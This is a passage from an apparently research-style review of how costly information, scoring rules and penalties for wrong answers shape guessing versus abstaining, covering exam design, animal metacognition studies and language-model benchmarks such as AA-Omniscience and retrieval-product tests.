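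The higher the charge per test, the smaller the lead the system should wait for before answering. At 0.01 per test, it should wait for a lead of three results. At 0.4, it should answer after a single test. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. If a laboratory repeats the test on the same contaminated sample, or a search returns two web pages containing the same copied mistake, the second result adds little to the first.

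Sometimes each purchase reveals a separate option instead of adding evidence about one question. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a problem of this sort in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a price for opening it, and can stop at any time and keep the best prize found. Weitzman gave each box a *reservation value*, the fallback prize at which the expected improvement from opening the box equals its price. A searcher who already had that fallback would be indifferent between opening the box and stopping.

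Imagine a system that can pay to try two methods on a task and then submit the better result. A risky method costs 0.06 and has a 0.3 chance of producing a solution worth 1 point. Otherwise it produces nothing. Its reservation value z satisfies

0.3 × (1 − z) = 0.06,

so z is 0.8. A safer method costs 0.09 and has a 0.9 chance of producing a solution worth 0.7. The same calculation, 0.9 × (0.7 − z) = 0.09, gives it a reservation value of 0.6.

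Weitzman's rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value first, and to stop once the best prize found is at least as good as every remaining reservation value. The system should therefore start with the risky method, even though that method alone earns 0.24 after its price and the safer one earns 0.54. Starting with the risky method gives an expected total of 0.618, against 0.591 for starting with the safer one. The system saves 0.09 if the risky method succeeds, and can still use the safer method if it fails.

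The rule works because opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Medical tests don't meet that condition, because they all give information about the same disease.

### When looking one step ahead fails

Planning a whole series of purchases takes a lot of computation. Valuing each purchase as if it were the last takes less, but in the repeated medical test it makes a system stop too early. After one result of A, the probability is 0.93 and a second test is worth 0.093 by itself, just under its price of 0.1. But if the second result were B, the probability would return to 0.6, where another test is well worth buying, and the 0.093 leaves out the value of that option. A system that looks only one test ahead averages 0.64 points, compared with 0.71 for one that plans the whole series.

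Looking only one purchase ahead fails completely when two facts are useful only together. Suppose the question is whether two flights leave from the same terminal, and each is equally likely to use terminal 1 or terminal 2. Learning one flight's terminal leaves the chance of a match at 0.5. With an error penalty of 3, the system still abstains, so either fact alone is worth 0. Both facts together are worth 1 point. If each costs 0.1, buying both gains 0.8, but a system that looks one purchase ahead buys neither.

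Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found such interactions in planning problems. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, gives a model incomplete records and has it question an operator who knows the missing facts. For each fact, a solver computes a "regret", which is the loss still possible under the safest plan if the fact remains unknown. This is a worst-case measure, not an expected value, but it also depends on the information the model already has.

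In one task, a planner schedules rides for two vehicles. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on ride times led to a regret of 0 when the planner knew only the records, and 0.141 when it knew all the other hidden facts. For the early return of one vehicle, the regret fell from 0.353 to 0.007 between the same two cases. A system that valued each fact separately at the start would ignore the ride limit, and one that never updated its estimates would keep overvaluing information about the vehicle's return.

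Looking one step ahead can still work well. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to decide when a language model should ask a user another question. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, then re-estimates them for each possible reply to each candidate question. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, or acts if no question has a positive net value. Across four tasks, including diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Those tasks probably had few questions that are useful only in combination.

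Looking further ahead quickly requires much more computation. With 20 yes-or-no questions to choose from, looking one step ahead means considering 40 possible replies, while looking two steps ahead means considering 1,520 sequences of replies. An alternative that takes less computation is to value a few promising pairs of questions, treating each pair as a single purchase.

### Paying for research that nobody can see

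So far, the examiner has seen each purchase and deducted its price, but often nobody can observe the effort behind an answer. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, studied a forecaster who can make a forecast more precise at a constant cost, when the person paying can verify neither the cost nor the precision. The payment then has to encourage both honesty and research. Osband found that having forecasters compete was much more valuable than letting them sort themselves by expertise.

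A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for honestly reporting what they believe, even if they have done no research. Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of 0.5 and earns 1 minus the Brier penalty. Reporting 0.5 earns 0.75. Research would move the probability to 0.6 or 0.4, with equal chances, and reporting the new probability would earn 0.76 on average. If the research costs 0.05, which is more than the 0.01 it adds, a forecaster who cares only about the score will skip it and report 0.5, which is honest and well calibrated but useless.

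In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the rule that makes such research most worthwhile when the range of possible scores is limited. When the quantity to forecast is a single number, the best rule amounts to a bet on whether the outcome will fall above or below the prior. With a prior of 0.5, a report above 0.5 earns 0.5 if the event happens and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. A report below 0.5 earns the reverse, and a report of exactly 0.5 earns 0. The forecaster who moves to 0.6 or 0.4 now gains 0.1 on average, which is more than the research's cost of 0.05. This gain is ten times as large as under the Brier score, although both rules have a range of one point.

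The gap can be even larger. Li and colleagues proved that if research is worth c under the best scoring rule, it may be worth only c² under a quadratic rule such as the Brier score. For example, research worth 0.01 under the best rule might be worth only 0.0001 under the quadratic rule.

One drawback of the bet is that its designer must know the prior. Without that knowledge, no rule can guarantee more than a constant multiple of what the quadratic rule guarantees. Another drawback is that the bet gives the same reward whether the forecaster reports 0.6 or 0.99, because it is a threshold score with all its weight at the prior. A small adjustment makes honesty strictly the best choice and barely weakens the incentive for research, but it adds only a small reward for distinguishing 0.6 from 0.99.

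When the same effort informs many answers, averaging their scores can weaken the incentive to make that effort. Li and colleagues consider students who grade each other's work by predicting whether it meets each of several criteria. A student who reads carefully may find one unusual mistake, which improves only one of the many scores being averaged. Li and colleagues instead score the student only on the criterion where the student's belief gives the highest expected score, so the reward for spotting a rare mistake is not averaged with the other scores.

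So far, research has been a single step that the forecaster either takes or skips. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies research that a forecaster can buy in small amounts. The forecaster must predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and can flip it today as many times as they like, at a cost of c per flip. Each flip improves the forecast less than the one before, so the forecaster stops when the next flip would add less than c to the expected score.

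For the Brier score and a coin whose true chance of heads is p, their formula gives approximately

√(p(1 − p)/c)

flips when c is small. With a fair coin and a cost of 0.0001, that is about 50 flips. Cutting the cost to a sixteenth raises the number to about 200, and since the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, it only halves the error. Multiplying all the scores by 16 would have the same effect as cutting the cost.

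To compare rules, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that a forecaster who does no research scores 0 on average and one who knows every coin's bias scores 1. When flips are very cheap, the expected error is about 10% larger under the quadratic rule than under the best possible rule, and about 3% larger under the logarithmic rule. So when research is cheap and gradual, the shape of the rule matters little and the size of the reward matters more. Shape can matter a lot when research is a single costly step that shifts beliefs only slightly. When flips are very cheap, looking only one flip ahead is also nearly optimal, unlike in the terminal example.

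### Choosing the prices

Charging directly for information avoids many of these difficulties when the examiner can see what a system buys, but the designer has to decide how many points to deduct. The charge might stand for money, computing time, a user's patience or a patient's discomfort, and each of these has to be converted into points. Dong and colleagues gave 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a patient, so the same charge per question is ten times larger relative to the reward in the animal game. If no conversion seems defensible, a designer can report the score separately from the money, time or discomfort involved, and compare systems at several levels of each.

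Prices also have to match the scoring scale. If the medical example rewarded abstaining with 0.75 points instead of penalizing errors, every difference between scores would be a quarter as large, and the test for the uncertain patient would be worth 0.15 instead of 0.6. At a price of 0.2, the test would be worth buying on the original scale but not on the new one.

A designer can state the price or leave the system to infer it. If the price is hidden, a system that asks too many questions may have reasoned well from a wrong guess about the price. Hiding the price does show what the system does by default, which matters because users seldom say how much they mind being interrupted. A designer who states the price can also vary it, as with error penalties, to test whether the system is acting out of habit. If every purchase has the same price, a system that maximizes its expected score will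 never buy more on average when that price rises.

Budgets create different incentives from charges. If a system may make five free searches per question and unused searches earn nothing, it has no reason to stop early. It should run the test even for the confident patient, where the gain is 0.04. A budget shared across questions works more like a charge, because a test used on one question is unavailable for another. With five tests for five uncertain patients and five confident ones, the system gains 3 points by testing the uncertain patients and only 0.2 by testing the others. Dong and colleagues combined a charge per question with a limit on the number of questions.

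Either approach has to define what counts as one purchase, since a system can save money by packing many questions into one. In Ask2Decide, where the operator may send at most 15 messages, asking "any other constraints?" could have revealed every hidden fact at once. Tang and colleagues therefore had the operator answer only questions about specific objects. They also planted facts that sound important but don't change the best plan, to distinguish models that merely ask a lot from models that ask about what matters.

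If the price is too low, the best policy is to buy everything, and the evaluation can't show whether a system can judge when information is worth buying. At 0.03, the medical test is worth buying for both patients, so training at that price would teach a system to order it every time. Nothing is worth buying when the price is too high, and the evaluation becomes an ordinary one of answering and abstaining. Under accuracy scoring, the system would guess for the uncertain patient instead of buying the test at any price above 0.3. With a penalty of 3, it would abstain at any price above 0.6.

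Even a price between the two values may separate good and bad policies only weakly. Suppose there are equal numbers of both kinds of patient. At a price of 0.1, the best policy earns 0.65 points per patient, always buying the test earns 0.62, and never buying it earns 0.4, so always buying scores only 0.03 points below the best policy. At a price of 0.32, the best policy earns 0.54, while always buying and never buying both earn 0.4.

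## How people and animals behave when guessing costs and opting out is allowed

Teachers took off points for wrong answers long before anyone tested a language model. On a multiple-choice question with k options, the usual penalty is 1/(k − 1), and a blank scores 0. In its advice to teachers, the University of Antwerp gives the values: 1 point on a true-or-false question, 1/2 with three options and 1/3 with four. A blind guess is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, so its expected score is

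1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 0.

Testing specialists call this formula scoring. Its break-even threshold is 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. A student must think the likeliest option has at least that chance of being right, so a student who cares only about the expected score never gains by leaving a blank. Robert Frary's *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* explains that this is intended. The instructions tell students to omit a question only when they would be guessing blindly among all the options.

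The penalty removes the average gain from blind guessing, but luck still affects the score. A student who guesses blindly on 20 five-option questions scores 0 points on average instead of 4, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

The SAT, an American college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer (Business Insider, *The Entire Strategy For Scoring High On The SAT Just Changed*). The College Board, which runs the exam, dropped the penalty in March 2016 to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies", according to Education Week (2014). It also cut the options per question from five to four, so a student who guesses blindly on 20 questions now gains 5 points on average.

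### Who leaves blanks

The College Board had reason to worry about strategy, because students differ in how willing they are to guess. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Katherine Baldiga (2014) gave 406 men and women in the Boston area practice questions from SAT history tests and varied whether wrong answers lost points. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, even though they knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

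Baldiga also measured attitudes to risk, which explained less than half of the gap between men and women. Stressing that the questions were a test did not change the gap. So a blank answer could reflect not knowing, dislike of risk, or something else, such as a dislike of being wrong.

Students' attitudes to risk still affect how many questions they skip when blanks earn points. In *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019) studied about 10,000 mathematics tests that gave points for blanks on half the questions. Girls and women left more of those questions blank than boys and men did, mainly because they were more averse to risk. In *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal prove that an error penalty and a matching reward for abstaining give the same incentive only to risk-neutral people, though a designer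 can adjust the two rules to make them equivalent for others.

These differences may matter less when students have a lot at stake and have practised under the rule. Akyol, Key and Krishna's *Hit or Miss?* (2016) analysed Turkey's university entrance exam, after which only about a third of candidates get a place. The exam had 180 questions with five options each, and a wrong answer lost 0.25 points. The researchers had no record of individual answers, so they used the distribution of scores to infer how readily students skipped questions. This was possible because certain totals become much more common when many students answer every question.

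In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, they estimate that high-ability men skipped a question unless they were about 26% sure of an answer, and high-ability women unless they were about 27% sure. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. The difference between men and women could matter only when that chance fell between their two cutoffs, where answering raised the expected score by only 0.08 points. Women made up 39.9% of the top 5% of scorers, compared with 40.2% in a simulation without the penalty for wrong answers.

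Weaker students were more willing to take risks, probably because a score below the qualifying mark was of little use to them. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, a field experiment with more than 500 economics students in Spain, found that risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. Women outscored men, especially on the part of the exam with penalties.

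Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, argue for penalties because guessing distorts scores more than risk aversion does. In their simulations of students with varying knowledge and attitudes to risk, the penalty that made scores follow knowledge most closely was relatively high. It disadvantaged cautious students, but this effect was small compared with the measurement error it removed. Simulations in the Turkish study also supported a higher penalty. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 improved the selection of students about as much as lengthening a section from 45 to 70 questions.

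That is a good argument for penalties in a long exam, where small errors of judgement average out. The argument is weaker if the examiner then counts only right answers. Akyol and colleagues imagine two students facing 80 equally hard questions. One answers 20 and gets 10 right, while the other answers 40 and gets 20 right. A standard statistical model that ignores skipping would rate the second student as twice as able, though both got half their answers right and may differ only in willingness to guess.

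### Marking by stated certainty

An examiner can learn little from a blank about how close the student was to answering. In 1966, Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proposed asking students for probabilities instead and marking these with a proper scoring rule. University College London has used a simpler version in medical teaching since 1994. Students answer each question and choose one of three certainty levels. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks depending on the level, and a wrong answer loses 0, 2 or 6.

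| Chance of being right | Expected marks at level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Level 1 is best below a probability of two-thirds, level 3 is best above 0.8, and level 2 is best in between. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for teachers who use the online course software, lists the same thresholds. A wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, so students have no reason to leave a question blank when they can label a guess as unsure.

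The physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin, who devised the scheme, reported on 17 end-of-year medical exams in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006). Each had 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. In *Dissemination of confidence-based assessment*, he reports that the marks became much better at predicting how the same students would do on other questions, so the certainty levels must have carried information about what students knew. The students may still have been poorly calibrated, since someone who is right only 70% of the time at level 3 can still be more accurate there than at level 1.

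Gardner-Medwin points out that students cannot expect to gain marks by consistently overstating or understating their certainty, but this applies only to expected marks. A student who needs 3 more marks to pass, with one question left, should choose level 3 even with a 50% chance of being right, because no other level can produce a pass. A cautious student might choose level 2 at a probability of 0.9, giving up half a mark on average to avoid the risk of losing 6. Most of the evidence on the scheme comes from Gardner-Medwin, its inventor. *Confidence Based Marking*, a chapter by Gardner-Medwin, calls it a puzzle that students readily embrace the method but teachers seldom use it.

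Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) returned to the fuller version from the 1960s in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*. They paid students to solve 36 visual puzzles with eight options each. Some students had a single token to place on one option, as in an ordinary test. Others could spread 80 tokens over the options, and a quadratic rule similar to the Brier score set their pay. Putting all the tokens on the right answer earned $2, putting them all on a wrong answer earned nothing, and spreading them evenly earned $1.13 whatever the answer was. A student who guessed at random and put every token on one option would earn $0.25 on average.

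Women did much better when they could spread their tokens, and they outperformed men on this measure. In Baldiga's test, people could express doubt only by giving up the question, so holding back lowered their scores. Harrison and colleagues conclude that women are more intelligent than men and that ordinary tests hide it. That conclusion depends on counting well-judged doubt as part of intelligence, but the experiment shows that the way a test lets people express doubt can change which group scores higher.

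### Animals that can decline a test

Animals can't state a probability, so researchers let them opt out. In the 1990s the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues began asking animals to make perceptual judgements, such as whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled with dots. A right answer earned food, a wrong one led to a time-out, and the animal could skip the trial by choosing an "uncertain" response. Some animals, including rhesus monkeys, chose "uncertain" mostly near the boundary between dense and sparse, where they made the most errors.

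Robert Hampton applied the idea to memory in 2001. Rhesus monkeys saw an image and, after a delay, chose between a memory test and a guaranteed but less attractive reward. They tended to decline the test when their memory was poor, and they were accurate when they took it. In a later experiment, *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys judged which of two images had appeared earlier in a list. They declined the harder comparisons more often and were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. The forced tests show how the animal would have done on an ordinary mix of questions.

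Critics replied that an animal could do all this without knowing anything about its own uncertainty. A monkey that often gets a time-out after medium densities could learn to press a third key for them, just as it learned one key for "dense" and another for "sparse". *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews two decades of attempts to rule out this explanation.

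One control is to delay feedback. Smith and colleagues let animals finish several trials before delivering all the rewards and time-outs together, so that the animals could not easily link an outcome to the image that caused it. Monkeys still skipped the hard trials. Another control is to change the task and check whether the animal opts out appropriately from the start. Rhesus monkeys have carried opting out over to new tasks. In one study, researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, and the monkey still opted out appropriately even though nothing on the screen had changed.

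An animal might also opt out because no answer attracts it strongly. To rule this out, experimenters make the animal decide whether to take the test before it appears, as Hampton did, or bet on its answer afterwards. The timing can change the result. Orangutans and gorillas looking for grapes under cups tended to take a smaller sure reward when they lacked information, but only one animal of each species did so when the offer came before the test.

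Hampton (2009), in *Converging evidence or multiple mechanisms?*, recommends controlling what the animal knows, so that researchers don't have to infer ignorance from its errors. In one such task, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen, and the animal can bend down and look before choosing. Looking takes effort, so the animal has to work for the information. When researchers made looking harder, apes and macaques cut back mainly on the looks they didn't need. Capuchin monkeys looked less whether or not they had seen the food go in.

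Capuchins are also reluctant to use the "uncertain" response, even when errors bring penalties. They readily learned a "medium density" response in the same kind of task, which makes it less likely that macaques treat "uncertain" as just another category. But capuchins tolerate risk well, and some opted out more when experimenters changed the rewards. Their failure to opt out may therefore reflect both knowledge and attitude to risk, as blanks in an exam do.

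Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple learned associations cannot fully explain how apes and some macaques behave. Researchers still disagree about what the animals know about themselves. Peter Carruthers and other philosophers argue that an animal could respond to risk or to a feeling of anxiety without representing its own ignorance. Some findings suggest that there is at least a separate process for judging confidence. High-contrast images made monkeys more confident but no more accurate, and temporarily deactivating parts of the frontal cortex made their bets worse without impairing their memory.

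### Contests with one winner

Forecasters who state probabilities for a living or for a prize can be tempted to misreport them. Sempere (2020), in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, points out that even under a proper scoring rule, finishing among the top few is a different goal from being accurate. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, study how to remove the incentive to misreport that this creates.

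Suppose two forecasters predict one event and the one with the lower Brier penalty wins. One of them believes the probability is 0.55 and expects the rival to report 0.6. An honest report of 0.55 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 45% chance. Any report above 0.6, whether 0.61 or 1, wins if the event happens, so exaggerating raises the forecaster's chance of winning to 55%.

Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery for each event. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning the lottery is

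1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

Whoever wins the most lotteries takes the prize. A forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with their own score, so the honest report that maximizes their expected score also maximizes that chance. This works over many events as long as the forecasters regard them as independent.

In the example, an honest report now gives a 50.1% chance of winning and a report of 0.65 gives 49.6%, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. But the forecaster with the better probability is barely more likely to win than the rival, so a contest needs many events before skill outweighs the random draw. *WOMAC* (2025) criticizes this added randomness and instead scores forecasters against a combination of their rivals' predictions, chosen for how well it fits the outcomes.

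### Applying these lessons to trained models

Human risk aversion is no guide to how a language model will respond to a penalty, because the model has no stake comparable to a university place. Training can still give the model a fixed tendency to answer, and the exam research shows why counting right answers cannot separate that tendency from knowledge. Forcing the model to answer can help separate them, as in the second pass that Pan and colleagues use to calculate their Refusal Index.

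The learned-response objection is stronger for models than for monkeys, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more frequent. Withholding feedback during a test proves little, since a model normally stops learning before the test begins and could have formed the association in training. Testing whether the behavior transfers to new situations is more informative. A developer who rewarded "I don't know" on trivia questions could test the model on medicine or law, with new penalties and a different way to decline. Following Hampton's advice, a developer could also train a model on some invented facts, withhold others of the same kind, and see which questions it declines.

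Training can also become a contest if a developer samples several responses and trains only on the highest-scoring one. Suppose a model has a 0.1 chance of being right on each attempt at a question, a right answer scores 1 point, and an error loses 3. Answering loses 2.6 points on average, but 16 independent attempts have an 81% chance of including at least one right answer. That answer would beat any abstention, so the developer would be training the model to guess despite the penalty. DeepSeek's method compares every response with the group's average, much as the forecasting lottery does, so wrong guesses count too.

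## How published benchmarks and shipped products score uncertainty

Most tests of language models still count only right answers, although exams for people have deducted marks for wrong ones for decades. To measure how common such scoring is among language model tests, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four well-known leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each use a single test: SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions. For each test, the researchers recorded whether the main score grades answers only as right or wrong and whether "I don't know" can earn any credit.

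Nine of the ten benchmarks gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, as a reply that doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors or invented details scores 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time, but its headline figure is accuracy.

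The review covers only ten tests and leaves out some that treat "I don't know" as correct. For example, HELM's wider collection includes a test of social bias in which a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing. The model must say who probably planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. But developers mostly advertise their models with the headline tests, and the review covers many of those.

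The pattern had changed only a little by late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, combines nine tests into an overall index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Only one, AA-Omniscience, explicitly gives credit for declining to answer, and that credit makes up 5% of the index.

Some of the other tests punish serious mistakes by withholding points. In AutomationBench-AA, an agent carries out office tasks in simulated business software and earns the percentage of its objectives that it completes, or 0 if it breaks any "guardrail", such as a rule against changing a particular record. Doing nothing also earns 0, so the agent can't lower its score by starting a task, but it can by continuing after it has completed some objectives. For example, if it has met 80% of its objectives and the last step will either finish the task or break a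 guardrail, it should take that step only if it is more than 80% likely to succeed.

Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions. GPT-5-mini therefore ranks higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points. To prefer o4-mini, a user would have to want answers with only an 8% chance of being right. When the penalty is between about 0.27 and 0.77 points, GPT-5-mini scores higher than a model that always abstains, but o4-mini does not.

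### Tests that subtract wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced Artificial Analysis' test with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Models answer from memory, without a search tool, and another language model grades the answers. The score is

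100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

An answer that is nearly right but too imprecise, such as "25" when the correct figure is 24.8, scores 0, the same as an abstention. The error penalty is 1, so the break-even threshold is 0.5. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state the penalty. A model could therefore be following the instruction whether it answers at 50% confidence or only at 90%.

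In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a system that never answered would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrong, which put its score near −10. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, after answering 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong.

Scores have risen a great deal since. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, with 3,000 questions, after removing the 600 it had already published and those that had become easy for models. Most models score lower on the new version, but the leader on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, still has a penalized score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but ranks third with a penalized score of 46.

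The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Together with its score, this implies that it gets about 58.6% of the questions right and 4.6% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 22% wrong. The table uses these estimates to show how the two models' answers would have scored under other penalties.

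| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 54 | 45 | 17 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher when the penalty for an error is below about 0.54 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher above that. A user collecting ideas that are easy to check might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, while a user looking up drug doses should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. But the prompt didn't mention a penalty of 3 or 9. If it had, Claude Fable 5.1 might have declined many more questions, so the last two columns are a poor guide to how well it could do.

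The hallucination rate is easy to misread because two models can give wrong answers equally often and still have very different rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, had a rate of 26% on the original test, while Claude Fable 5.1's calculated rate on the new one is about 69%. Both gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. Haiku's rate was lower because it answered only 16% of the questions correctly, which left far more for it to decline. Its score was about −6, below the baseline for always abstaining.

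A system that never answers has a hallucination rate of 0. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on the penalized score. With so few errors, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis doesn't use the penalized score in its overall index. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This combination can lower a model's total for a right answer. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and declines 10, roughly as Claude Fable 5.1 did. It earns 6.8 + 1.56 = 8.36 index points. If it had correctly answered one of the questions it declined, it would have earned 6.9 + 1.45 = 8.35, because its 22 errors would be a share of the 31 questions it didn't get right, instead of 32. If it had declined one of the questions it got wrong, it would have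 earned 8.52. Either change would add one point to the penalized score. A model that never answers would earn 5 index points from this test, a third of the maximum.

### What the developers use

Anthropic has adopted the same scale for its own tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report Anthropic published with the model in 2026, includes a "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues cite this score as arguably better than accuracy.

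The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. Any penalty above 0 for a wrong answer is consistent with that ranking, so a model could follow it with a break-even threshold of 0.01 or 0.99. OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), so the ranking is best read as the company's position in December 2025.

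Google's FACTS suite combines four tests of factual accuracy into one percentage. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, at 68.8%. It also reported that the model's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on questions that need a search, and 35% lower on questions answered from memory. A lower error rate could come from answering more questions correctly or from declining to answer more of them.

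Gemini 3 Pro's lead comes mostly from how much it knows. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the model also led the original AA-Omniscience test, with 13 points, and its accuracy was 14 points above the previous best. But its hallucination rate was 88%, so it usually guessed when it didn't know the answer. A model that knows enough can therefore lead a test that penalizes errors, even if it rarely abstains.

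Later models have improved in both respects. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. If GPT-6 Astra had declined more questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen unless it had also learned many more facts. The totals cannot rule out this combination, but a second pass like the one Pan and colleagues use could.

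### Questions that nobody can answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, so a model that knows enough never needs to abstain. *AbstentionBench*, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, tests whether models recognize when a question has no good answer. It draws on 20 datasets of questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers, among other problems. In tests of 20 models, larger ones were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason through problems made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

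In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems sharply reduced refusals. A model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for noticing that a number is missing.

The newer results show that reasoning training doesn't have to produce this habit. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon both reason before answering, but their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience were 92% and 4%, respectively. The rates come from different versions of the test, though the change in questions is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Low hallucination rates are only indirect evidence that newer models would do better on *AbstentionBench*, because a model that abstains when it can't recall a date may still answer a question with a false premise.

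### Retrieval products that were not told the penalty

Companies often want a chatbot to answer from their own documents. In a retrieval product, a search system finds passages in those documents and a language model writes an answer from them. If the documents don't contain the answer, the product should report that no answer was found.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three such products: OpenAI's, running GPT-5.4; Google's, running Gemini 3 Flash; and CustomGPT.ai's, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also tested GPT-5.4 without documents. Each system answered the same 1,000 short factual questions three times, and every product had the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each question. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without being told which product had produced them, and all three agreed 98.9% of the time.

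When the researchers checked the documents, they found that 18 of the questions could not be answered from them. They kept these questions to test whether a product would decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4, which makes the break-even threshold 0.8. Any answer to one of the 18 questions also lost 4 points, even if it was correct, because the product could not have found it in the documents.

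The researchers didn't tell the products about this scoring. They instructed the OpenAI and Google products to rely on the documents and gave them a phrase for declining to answer. The CustomGPT.ai product didn't receive that instruction because its platform doesn't accept a system message with each request.

| System | Right | Declined | Average score | Share of the 18 uncovered questions answered |
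|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 | 22% |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 | 98% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | −1.933 | – |

Google's product had the highest accuracy but fell behind OpenAI's on the penalized score. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. All three products were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they answered, so they differed much more in their choices about when to decline.

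The difference is clearest on the 18 uncovered questions. Google's product answered in 53 of 54 trials, despite instructions to rely on the documents. It was right 33 times (62%), presumably because the model remembered the fact from training. That is well below the 80% needed to break even under the penalty. Even if each correct guess had earned a point, these 53 answers would have lost 47 points, while abstaining would have lost none.

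Eighteen questions are enough to distinguish Google's product from the other two, but too few to rank those two against each other, because each answered only a handful.

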